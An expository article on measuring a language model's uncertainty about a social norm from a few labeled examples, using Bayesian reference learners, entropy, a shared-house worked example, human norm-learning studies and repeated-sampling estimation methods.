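# Measuring a language model's uncertainty about a norm after a few examples

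## What it means for a model to be uncertain about a norm

A norm is a rule about which acts a group allows and which it forbids. Most people learn norms without reading them, by seeing others object to a few acts and inferring the rest. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants, face a similar task when a user shows them a few examples of what a group accepts and then asks about a new act. A few examples usually fit several norms, so some uncertainty about which norm applies should remain. Researchers can measure that uncertainty and compare it with what probability theory prescribes.

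Consider a shared house. Housemates object when someone takes food labeled with another person's name, and nobody has explained the rule behind the objections. The norm could protect:

- N1: labeled food only;
- N2: all food that someone else bought, labeled or not;
- N3: everything that someone else bought, shampoo and batteries included.

These are the candidate norms. Each objection supplies a labeled case, which is a described act and the group's verdict on it ("forbidden" or "allowed"). The "label" is the verdict, not the sticker on the yogurt. If people put their names only on food they bought, the candidates are nested, so N2 forbids everything that N1 forbids, and N3 forbids all of that and more.

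People seem to weigh such evidence roughly in line with probability theory. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans to judge scenes such as a diner leaving a tray on the table while an onlooker either objects or keeps quiet. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after the diner left the tray, and more likely again if the onlooker objected. A littering scene gave the same pattern. In that scene, a Bayesian model in which both norms and personal desires drive behavior correlated with participants' estimates at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a version without norms. In the tray scene, both versions correlated at 0.94, so that half of the experiment is weaker evidence.

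Tan and Ong asked whether a norm exists. In the shared house, the question is how widely a norm applies. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir study this question for rules that bind only one group. They argue that learners acquire such a rule by ordinary statistical inference when the evidence fits it, without needing a tribal bias.

### Bayes' rule and entropy

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each candidate norm before seeing any cases. Someone who has lived in many shared houses might start with most of the probability on N2.

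The likelihood is how probable the observed cases are if a given norm is the true one. It depends on how the cases arise. Suppose housemates complain about breaches as they happen. The newcomer should eventually hear a complaint about shampoo if N3 is true, so a month of complaints about labeled food alone is less probable under N3 than under N1. If someone instead picks the acts in advance and the housemates only give verdicts, a "forbidden" on labeled food is equally probable under all three norms and leaves the prior unchanged.

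Multiplying each norm's prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior over norms: their probabilities after the cases. That is Bayes' rule. With D for the observed cases, the posterior probability of N1 is

P(N1 | D) = P(D | N1) P(N1) / [P(D | N1) P(N1) + P(D | N2) P(N2) + P(D | N3) P(N3)]

and the other two follow the same pattern. The learner can also proceed case by case. As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set it out, the posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next, provided the observations are independent of each other once the true hypothesis is given. On that assumption the order of the cases makes no difference to the final posterior.

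Bayes' rule applies only to a given list of candidate norms. A norm missing from the list, such as one that protects only the food of whoever complains loudest, starts at probability zero and stays there. Wu (2026) makes a related point about causal learning in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*: updating explains how probabilities change over a set of hypotheses, but not how the learner came to have them.

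Entropy condenses a posterior into one number, in bits:

H = −[P(N1 | D) log₂ P(N1 | D) + P(N2 | D) log₂ P(N2 | D) + P(N3 | D) log₂ P(N3 | D)]

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one norm is certain (a term with probability zero counts as zero) and reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally probable. It does not depend on which norm has which probability, so a learner can become steadily more certain while settling on the wrong norm. A test of a learner therefore has to measure both how much uncertainty is left and which norms the learner considers probable.

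### Sure of the verdict, unsure of the norm

Someone who asks a model "may I take the yogurt with Ana's name on it?" learns almost nothing about its uncertainty over norms. All three candidates forbid it. The verdict probability, which is the probability that a new act is forbidden, averages over the candidates:

P(forbidden | act, D) = sum over the norms of P(forbidden | act, norm) × P(norm | D)

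For the yogurt every norm contributes its full share and the sum is one, whatever the posterior. Other acts split the candidates.

| Act | N1 | N2 | N3 | Verdict probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating yogurt with Ana's name on it | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 1 |
| Drinking unlabeled milk that Ana bought | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | P(N2) + P(N3) |
| Using Ana's shampoo | allowed | allowed | forbidden | P(N3) |

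The milk and the shampoo are diagnostic cases because the candidate norms give different verdicts on them. Together, their probabilities determine the whole posterior. The shampoo's probability is P(N3), the milk's probability minus the shampoo's is P(N2), and one minus the milk's probability is P(N1).

The table follows from a general formula in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025), which splits the entropy of a prediction into two parts. The first is the average uncertainty that would remain if the hidden rule were known, for example because housemates sometimes let things slide. The second is the information about the rule that one could expect to gain from seeing the outcome. This second part is zero for the yogurt, even when the three norms are equally probable, and positive for the milk as long as both verdicts are still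 possible. Because a verdict has only two values, the second part can never exceed one bit, so a single verdict cannot remove all 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the norm.

Even on a diagnostic case, one prediction can mislead, because a single next prediction does not identify the distribution behind it, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model gives "forbidden" a probability of one half for the shampoo. It could have a posterior with half its weight on N3, or it could be fully confident that the house is laxer and people object to borrowed shampoo half the time. A further case would separate the two, because after seeing one objection over shampoo, a learner that assumes firm norms would be certain of the next objection, while one that assumes the laxer house would stay at one half.

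### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens added to the context.

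The network's last step produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the formula that turns the score x of token k into a probability:

p(k) = exp(x(k) / T) / sum over all tokens i of exp(x(i) / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it more evenly. If a model at temperature 1 gives "forbidden" 75% and "allowed" 25%, a ratio of three to one, then at temperature 0.5 the ratio squares to nine to one and "forbidden" rises to 90%. The answers look much more certain even though the network has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary one for measuring confidence.

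The user writes a few labeled cases into the prompt, each an act with its verdict, then adds a new act and leaves the verdict for the model to fill in. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that this in-context learning does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It changes only the context and the network's temporary activity. They also warn that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, apparently because much of what examples convey is the task and the format of the answer. If a model's answers become more certain after three labeled cases, it may have learned the norm, or it may have learned only to reply with one of two words.

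Most models that people talk to have also gone through post-training, which turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on people's preferences between responses. This changes the model's probabilities as well as its style. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the calibration of three models of one lineage, meaning how closely each model's confidence matches how often it is right. The original model and a version trained on instructions were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training, whose confidence was far from its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this loss of calibration as general and notes that it occurs even when accuracy improves.

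Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the context, so the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning. The reasoning may lead to N1 in one run, which makes "allowed" nearly certain for the milk, and to N2 in another.

Reasoning can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues invented a protein-classification task with eight classes and put the prior and all the other necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, models strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen, at least where the posterior had a closed formula. The complaints about yogurt in the shared house don't come with a prior or any other probabilities. A model could apply Bayes' rule flawlessly to them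 and still differ from another Bayesian, because it started from a different prior or assumed a different source for the cases.

### The implied posterior

A user sees only text and, with some models, token probabilities. From these outputs we can infer a posterior over norms that would account for them, which we call the model's implied posterior. It describes the outputs, whether or not the network computes anything like a posterior.

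There is a theoretical reason to hope for more. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studies models trained on documents that each follow one hidden concept. To predict such text well, a model must in effect infer the concept. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt. This is the verdict probability above, with "concept" in place of "norm". The proof covers an artificial family of documents and the experiments used a small synthetic dataset, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for models trained on ordinary web text.

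A model's outputs also may not fit any posterior. If a model gives "forbidden" a higher probability for the shampoo than for the milk, no posterior over the three firm norms can account for the answers, because N2 would need a negative probability. Filbry and colleagues often found this kind of incoherence when they asked related questions in separate chats. Outputs can also depend on the order of the examples. Jayasekera and colleagues cite a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which says that predictions that ignore this order behave as if they came from a Bayesian model with some hidden parameter. They add that language models often fail this condition, and they average over shuffled examples to come closer to it. *BED-LLM* (2025) also separates model outputs from Bayesian updating, using different symbols for a probability conditioned on evidence and a probability that merely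 changes when evidence enters the context.

Even if a model's outputs fit a posterior, that would not show that the model holds the posterior and acts on it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian flight recommender. It chose the same flight as the recommender 84% of the time, compared with a third by chance. But different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so they had to examine the network's internal activity to find out what produced the agreement. Keeling and Street ask whether language models have degrees of belief at all, in the sense that people do. They think it is plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use an implied posterior without answering this question, because using one doesn't commit them to a view about the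 model's mind.

Measuring a model's uncertainty about a norm requires a way to get probabilities out of the model. Keeling and Street sort the usual methods into three groups, all of which apply to norms. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times in fresh contexts and counting the answers. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, such as "forbidden", as the continuation of its input. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked for one.

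The first question is whether, as labeled cases accumulate, the model's uncertainty shrinks and shifts like that of a reference learner, an explicit Bayesian model that sees the same cases. The second is whether the three readings give the same posterior for the same model and cases. If they do not, the answer to the first question will depend on the reading. For example, a model may look Bayesian by its token probabilities but not by its stated confidence.

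## Building the Bayesian learner to compare with

Suppose a model's answers imply an entropy of 0.9 bits after three labeled cases. Whether that is too much or too little uncertainty depends on what the cases support, so we compare it with the entropy of a Bayesian reference learner given the same cases. Building the learner means listing the candidate norms, giving each a prior, specifying how the cases are generated, and allowing for cases that break the pattern. Its entropy can then be calculated from these choices and the three cases.

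### The shared house in numbers

Suppose 16 kinds of incident can happen in the house, all equally often. Four involve labeled food, four involve unlabeled food that someone else bought, and eight involve other people's shampoo, batteries and the like. N1 forbids 4 of the 16, N2 forbids 8 and N3 forbids all 16. The newcomer has no reason to favor any of the three norms, so each starts with probability 1/3, which gives an initial entropy of 1.58 bits.

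The newcomer learns only from complaints. With probability 0.9, a complaint concerns an incident from the forbidden set, each member being equally likely. With probability 0.1, it could concern any of the 16, perhaps because a housemate is in a bad mood or misremembers whose eggs they were. That second part is the noise. The likelihood of a complaint about one particular incident is therefore

P(incident | norm) = 0.9 / (number of incidents the norm forbids) + 0.1 / 16, if the norm forbids the incident

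P(incident | norm) = 0.1 / 16, if it does not

For yogurt with Ana's name on it, this gives 0.231 under N1, 0.119 under N2 and 0.0625 under N3. All three norms forbid taking the yogurt, but under N1 most of the probability falls on four incidents, while under N3 it is spread over sixteen. Because the priors are equal, the posterior for N1 is 0.231 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, or 0.56. For each further complaint about labeled food, the learner multiplies by the same three likelihoods again.

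| Complaints so far | N1 | N2 | N3 | Entropy (bits) | Probability that Ana's unlabeled milk is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| 1 labeled food | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| 2 labeled food | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 labeled food | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 4 labeled food | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 labeled food, then 1 unlabeled | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.58 |

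The second complaint lowers the entropy about twice as much as the first, although both are of the same kind.

Then somebody complains about unlabeled eggs. Under N1 this complaint can only be noise, and it is 19 times as probable under N2. N2 becomes slightly more probable than N1, and the entropy rises from 0.39 bits to 1.12. So a good learner can become less certain as evidence comes in, and a test that rewards a model just for growing more certain would penalize the right response. One more complaint about unlabeled food would raise the probability of N2 to 0.94 and lower the entropy to 0.37 bits.

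This rise depends on the assumed noise probability. A learner that assumed no noise would put 0.94 on N1 after four complaints, then zero on N1 and 0.97 on N2 after the fifth. Its entropy would fall from 0.36 bits to 0.20 even though it had switched from N1 to N2. With a noise probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, N1 would still lead after the eggs, by 0.65 to 0.33. An experimenter who doesn't know how capricious the housemates are should compute curves for several noise probabilities and not treat any one of them as the correct answer.

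The prior matters most at the start. A newcomer who has lived in many shared houses might give N2 a prior of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. After one complaint about labeled food, this newcomer still favors N2, by 0.55 to 0.36. After four, N1 leads with 0.82, but the entropy is 0.70 bits, compared with 0.39 in the table. It therefore makes sense to measure the probabilities the model assigns before the first case and use them as the reference learner's prior.

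The assumption that all incidents happen equally often can also easily be wrong. If nobody in the house ever borrows shampoo or batteries, there is nothing to complain about, so the lack of such complaints is weak evidence about whether N3 is true. Researchers can measure likelihoods instead of assuming them. Tan and Ong asked some of their participants how people would probably act, and how onlookers would probably react, with and without a norm. They put those answers into their models and compared the results with other participants' judgments.

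### Who picked the cases

All of this assumes that complaints arise unprompted, from acts the norm forbids. Suppose the newcomer instead chooses four acts involving labeled food and asks about each one. The likelihood is then the probability of the verdict given the act under each norm. Because the three norms agree on these acts, the posterior stays at 1/3 each and the entropy at 1.58 bits. Noise in the answers doesn't change this as long as it is the same for every norm.

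In that case, a flat curve is correct. A model whose uncertainty fell to 0.39 bits after these answers would be badly overconfident, though the same drop would be exactly right after four complaints. Psychologists call the assumption behind the complaints strong sampling and the assumption behind the kitchen questions weak sampling.

The newcomer can also learn far more by asking about diagnostic cases than by waiting for complaints. If the norms are firm and the answers are honest, one question about the milk and one about the shampoo are always enough to identify which of the three norms holds.

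Prompts with labeled cases usually list acts with a verdict after each, but seldom state how the acts were chosen. If every verdict is "forbidden", the list could be a month of complaints or a badly designed questionnaire. An experimenter who leaves this open cannot call either a falling or a flat uncertainty curve a mistake. A better design would give the model the same four cases twice, each time with a different account of where they came from. A Bayesian learner should end near 0.39 bits with one account and stay at 1.58 bits with the other. A model that gives the same curve both times is ignoring how the cases arose, even if that curve matches the Bayesian learner's for one of the accounts.

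Cases can also come from someone who is trying to teach. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people learned rules and then made inferences about acts that no rule mentioned. Those who had learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who had learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Both inferences are reasonable if a teacher picks whatever is most useful to mention. For example, a housemate who tells a newcomer only "help yourself to the tea and the salt" has probably also implied that the shampoo is off limits. People who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer that other acts were allowed, though less so when an act was potentially harmful.

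### How people do it

The size principle is the preference for the smallest norm that fits the cases. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used it to explain why people read moral rules narrowly even when they have little evidence and it also fits wider rules. In their example, someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with a die that has either four sides or ten. Either die could have produced the sequence, but it is 2.5⁸, or about 1,500, times as probable with the four-sided one.

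Small children seem to reason this way about words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes an experiment where three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general. When they heard it for three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. Lopez, one of Nichols's co-authors, thinks children could learn the moral difference between acting and failing to act in the same way, for instance by noticing that adults scold them more for taking a cookie than for not sharing one. In reply to a reader's question, Lopez adds that the inference relies on the learner expecting the examples to be random and representative. This is the complaint assumption again, and without it three Dalmatians would be no better evidence than one that the word means only Dalmatians.

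In the moral experiments, people often needed less evidence than the size principle seems to require. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 work saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, and inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it. In the shared house example, one complaint brings the probability of N1 only to 0.56. A strong conclusion from one case suggests a strong prior, and Ayars and Nichols investigated where such a prior could come from. They first taught people either three rules against allowing an outcome or three rules against producing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing were more likely to read the next rule that way too, and three such rules had more effect than one. Ayars and Nichols call this learned expectation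 about rules in general an overhypothesis. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of rules, so the model's prior is unlikely to be uniform either.

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) is the most direct test of the size principle on norms. The experimenters showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. Most participants saw two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." The question was whether the rule applied only to that group or to everyone. The experimenters varied that group's share of the population, because four violators from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence under a rule for everyone, while four from a large majority would not.

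Their likelihood is (1/size)ⁿ for n violations, which is the house formula without noise. Their later paper, *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), compared an unbiased version of this model, with equal priors, to adults' judgments. The last column below, derived from that paper's figures, gives the prior odds in favor of the wide rule that a Bayesian would need to match the adults, if we treat the share of people who chose the wide rule as a posterior probability.

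| Sampled group's share of the island | Wide rule, unbiased model | Wide rule, adults | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.28 | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | about 2 to 1 |

The adults moved in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that they noticed the group sizes. They also chose the wide rule far more often than the unbiased model did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people update like Bayesians with a prior that favors inclusive rules. But no single prior fits all four rows, because the prior odds would have to be about a hundred times higher in the first row than in the last. Whatever their prior, people responded to the evidence less than the model does. Perhaps some did not think the four violators were drawn at random, in which case they were right to respond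 less.

The participants' confidence fits the model no better. When the sampled group made up 20%, 50% and 80% of the island, the unbiased model's entropy over the two rules was 0.02, 0.32 and 0.87 bits. The adults' average confidence that they knew the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.38, 4.77 and 4.71, with no significant differences. These ratings could also reflect doubt that the rule was about ribbons at all, not just doubt about its scope. Still, the human data support the direction of the model's updating much better than the amount of uncertainty it has left.

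The 2023 paper adds results from 120 children aged five to eight. With a 20% minority, the five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time, and the seven- and eight-year-olds did so 38% of the time. The younger children's judgments did not vary with group size, though the rules they stated did.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built artificial agents that work out norms from ordinary behavior, which nobody in the experiments above had to do. In their simulated world, agents gather apples, and a river gets dirty and needs cleaning. A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps and considers 68 candidate norms. The experienced agents follow five of these, two prohibitions and three obligations. The newcomer has no complaints to learn from. To calculate the likelihood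 under a given norm, it uses planning to work out what an agent pursuing its own rewards would do if that norm held, and compares that with what the experienced agents did.

By the end of the 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted an average of 83% of the five practiced norms across 13 runs. A norm counted as accepted at a probability of 0.95. Only 32% of the norms it accepted were ones the others practiced, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. More evidence led it to accept more of the practiced norms, but also more false ones.

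The newcomer inferred some of the false norms only because the forbidden behavior never happened. The agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden. It made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's belief in the duty stuck at about 0.4.

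A shortcut in the computation also produced false norms. To avoid going through every combination of 68 norms, the agents updated each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. In the shared house, suppose N1, N2 and N3 again start at 1/3, but each is compared only with having no norm, in which case complaints fall at random on any of the 16 incidents. After four complaints about labeled food, N1 reaches 0.99 and N2 reaches 0.87. When the norms are compared with each other, N2 falls to 0.06 on the same evidence, because N1 already accounts for the complaints. A reference learner with only three candidates doesn't need the shortcut, but a language model that rates N1 and N2 in separate conversations may well reproduce it.

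### Are the candidates too crude?

Nichols's *Rational Rules* (2021) extends this approach into a general theory of how people acquire moral rules. A published review, sympathetic to the view that much of morality is innate, objects that the book's rules are far too simple. Ordinary moral knowledge covers self-defense, duress, honest mistakes, negligence and the duty to rescue, and an experiment in which people choose between a narrow and a wide version of one rule does not show that anyone could learn all that from examples. The review adds that the learner has concepts such as intention and cause, as well as the list of candidate rules, before learning starts.

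May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, is friendlier but makes a similar point. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unwashed dishes, and parents rarely spell out the exceptions to a rule. May also gives part of the reply. The size principle favors the narrow reading only when no evidence supports a wider one, and a learner who hears complaints about omissions can infer a rule that covers them. The eggs were evidence of this kind in the shared house. The learner can also handle exceptions, because "labeled food, unless it is about to go off" is one more candidate rule, with a smaller forbidden set.

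That reply works for any particular exception, but not for all of them at once. Sixteen incidents allow 65,535 non-empty sets of forbidden acts. If all of them are candidates with equal priors, the best one is always the set that contains exactly the incidents someone has complained about. Partington and colleagues repeat a point from earlier work on word learning, that such a learner would never generalize. So whoever writes the short list, or a prior that has the same effect, has already done much of the learning. I think this is a serious criticism of a theory of moral development, and more examples of successful learning from short lists will not answer it.

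A reference learner only has to compute what follows from the cases once the candidate norms are fixed, not where norms come from. A crude list of candidates is therefore acceptable if the prompt tells the language model that exactly one of N1, N2 and N3 holds, because the model and the learner are then solving the same problem. Without the list, the model may reasonably put some probability on a norm with exceptions, so a gap between its answers and the learner's no longer shows that the model made an error.

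### When the list is open

Outside an experiment, nobody provides a list of possible norms. The simplest remedy is to add a fourth option, "none of these", with a prior of, say, 0.1. It also needs a likelihood, and the obvious choice is to spread its probability evenly over all 16 incidents. After four complaints about labeled food, the probability of "none of these" drops to 0.002.

But the "none of these" option is useful mainly for complaints outside the 16 incidents, such as one about music at midnight, which none of the three norms predicts. No complaint among the 16 can distinguish it from N3, because both spread their probability evenly over those incidents. The option also fails when the true norm is narrower than any of the three listed. Suppose the house protects only Ana's yogurt, and all four complaints are about it. A norm covering only the yogurt would make those complaints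 more than 200 times as probable as N1 does, yet the probability of "none of these" falls and that of N1 rises to 0.93.

The alternative is to have something propose new norms as the cases come in. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply the prior over norms. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, built a learner along these lines, though for abstract rules and not for social norms. A language model, in their case mainly GPT-4, looks at the examples and proposes rules. Each rule has a description in English and a short program that applies it. From there on, explicit computation takes over:

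1. The prior favors rules with short descriptions.
2. The likelihood checks whether the program gives the right answer on each example, with an initial allowance of 1 in 100 for mislabeled examples in two of the three tasks.
3. The system keeps a limited number of weighted rules. When a new example arrives, the language model revises some of them.
4. The system reweights the rules by how well they explain everything so far, then drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones.

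The language model only has to generate the right rule at some point, not estimate its probability.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on 250 list-processing rules that people had also tried to learn from examples. With only five proposals at a time, the system predicted which rules people find hard, and did so better than an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000 candidates. They also used Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of colored shapes and learn whether each one obeys a hidden rule. There the system matched people's answers better than either a language model alone or a Bayesian learner designed for that game.

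However, the learner that best matches people is not necessarily the most accurate. In Zendo, more computation eventually made the fit to people worse. In a task with number categories, the system reproduced people's tendency to stick with what the first examples suggested, which exact Bayesian updating with independent cases does not have. A reference learner should therefore use as many proposals as is practical, and the experimenter should run it on the cases in several orders. If its answers change with the order, the experimenter can't use it to show that a language model's order effects are mistakes.

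Such a system would need two changes to handle the shared house. In Zendo the player builds the arrangement before getting the verdict, so the likelihood is the one for the kitchen questions. For complaints, the likelihood would have to account for how many incidents each proposed norm forbids. The prior on description length would also need adjusting. In the number task, each extra word divides a rule's prior by about 2.7. A single complaint about labeled food favors N1 over N2 by a factor of only 1.9, so one unnecessary word in N1 would outweigh the complaint.

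Using a language model to propose the learner's norms also risks circularity, because the learner is then used to evaluate a language model. If the learner and the tested model both omit the same norm, they will agree, and the agreement will look like good Bayesian updating. Collecting proposals from several models and from people reduces that risk, and the experimenter can add the norm that generated the cases if it is missing from the proposals.

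## Reading uncertainty from repeated answers

A formula gives the reference learner's probabilities for N1, N2 and N3, but an experimenter has to estimate a language model's probabilities from what it writes. The most direct way is repeated sampling. It needs only text, so it also works on models whose makers don't reveal token probabilities.

### Collecting the answers

The prompt explains how complaints arise in the house, lists the complaints so far and asks one question. The experimenter sends the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. Parikh (2026) warns in *The One-Word Census* that some providers don't apply the temperature a user requests, so the experimenter can be sure of the setting only on a model they run directly.

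New conversations matter because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits while showing it all the digits it had produced so far. The overall counts were roughly even, but the model tended to jump away from its latest answers. When they requested 1,024 digits in a single reply, the digits sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. A list of ten guesses about the house would have the same problem, because a model that has written N1 seven times may add an N3 for variety.

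If the question offers the three norms as options, their order also affects the answers. Gu and colleagues told models to pick at random from left, right, up, down and fire, and the models favored "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favored "left" and "right". Three norms can be listed in six orders, so 60 draws allow ten for each order.

Shuffling the options can also create spread unrelated to the house. A model that always picks the middle option would give each norm a third of the answers, and the entropy would be 1.58 bits. Computing the entropy within each order as well as for the pooled answers can reveal this. If it is near zero within each order and high overall, the variation comes from the order of the options.

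An experimenter can also ask the model for verdicts on particular acts instead of a norm. After two complaints about labeled food, the reference learner assigns probability 0.75 to N1, 0.20 to N2 and 0.05 to N3. A model that answers in those proportions should call taking Ana's unlabeled milk forbidden in 25% of its answers and taking her shampoo forbidden in 5%. The estimate of P(N2) is the difference between these two rates. If each act is asked about in ten separate conversations, there is about a one in twenty chance that the model will call the shampoo forbidden more often than the milk, which would make the estimate negative. Asking for both verdicts in one reply mostly avoids this. "Allowed" for both then counts as N1, "forbidden" for the milk alone as N2, and "forbidden" for both as N3.

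Verdicts can vary because the question is vague. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, and both are right because Meighen succeeded Borden that July. Similarly, "May I use Ana's milk?" could mean a splash in a cup of tea or the whole carton, so the prompt should specify the amount.

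### Grouping norms stated in free text

Giving the model a list of options reveals that the answer is on the list. An open question ("What is the rule here?") avoids this, but the model answers in sentences, and the experimenter has to decide which answers state the same norm. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) follow the common procedure of grouping two texts together if each entails the other. Each group's share of the answers is then its estimated probability, and the entropy formula applies as before.

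Entailment is hard to judge for short rules. "Respect people's labels" sounds like N1, but it would also protect a labeled bottle of shampoo. To check these judgments, the experimenter puts each stated norm into a new conversation without the complaints and asks the model what verdict the norm implies for the yogurt, the milk and the shampoo. Norms with the same pattern of verdicts go into one group, and a pattern that matches none of N1, N2 and N3 gets its own group. This check can't separate norms that agree on every act tested. "Respect people's labels" and N1 agree on all three, so the list also needs a labeled shampoo bottle.

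In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system, each rule comes with a program that applies it, which would make the comparison automatic. However, the system gives the language model the earlier hypotheses when asking for new ones. That helps the search, but counting the proposals would then not estimate the probability the model assigns to each hypothesis.

Even careful people disagree about how to group answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two annotators sorted free-form moral advice into five verdicts. They agreed on 66% of the responses, and on 89% when counting only whether the advice blamed the person asking. Sorting errors will therefore cause some of the spread across neighboring groups.

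### How much ten draws can tell

McCabe and colleagues and Nan and colleagues both used ten draws per question, which is typical. Suppose a model answers in exact proportion to the learner's posterior after two complaints. The standard error of a norm's share of the answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the norm's probability and n is the number of draws. The chance that the norm never appears is (1 − p)ⁿ. For N3, p is 0.055 before rounding.

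| Draws | Standard error on N1 | Chance that N3 never appears | Average shortfall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The last column uses a standard approximation, (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) for K possible answers and n draws. An exact calculation for ten draws gives 0.16 bits. Entropy estimated from the draws is too low on average because norms that never appear add nothing to it, and because chance makes the shares of the others look more uneven than their underlying probabilities.

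A typical result would be eight answers for N1 and two for N2. The entropy of these answers is 0.72 bits, which is closer to the learner's value after three complaints (0.64) than to the correct value after two (1.00). An experimenter could easily conclude that the model overreacts to evidence, even though it is doing exactly what the learner does. If one of the eight N1 answers had been N3 instead, the entropy would have been 1.16 bits.

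McCabe and colleagues found the same bias in five language models by comparing estimates from ten draws with estimates from 100. They adapt a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many they have missed. If ten answers include seven for N1, two for N2 and one for N3, only N3 appears exactly once, so the estimated probability of norms not yet seen is about a tenth. If there are eight for N1 and two for N2, no norm appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though N3 is missing. Their version also uses how similar the answers are in meaning. On a set of biomedical questions, it more than halved the mean squared error of the entropy estimates for all five models.

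Such corrections are most useful for open questions, where nobody knows how many norms the model might give. When the prompt lists the three norms, it is simpler to draw more answers and compare them with the same number of draws from the target distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) measure how far a model's answers are from a target distribution, then subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show after the same number of draws. For the house, the experimenter can simulate many sets of ten draws from the learner's posterior, compute the entropy of each set, and check whether the model's entropy falls within the range of those values.

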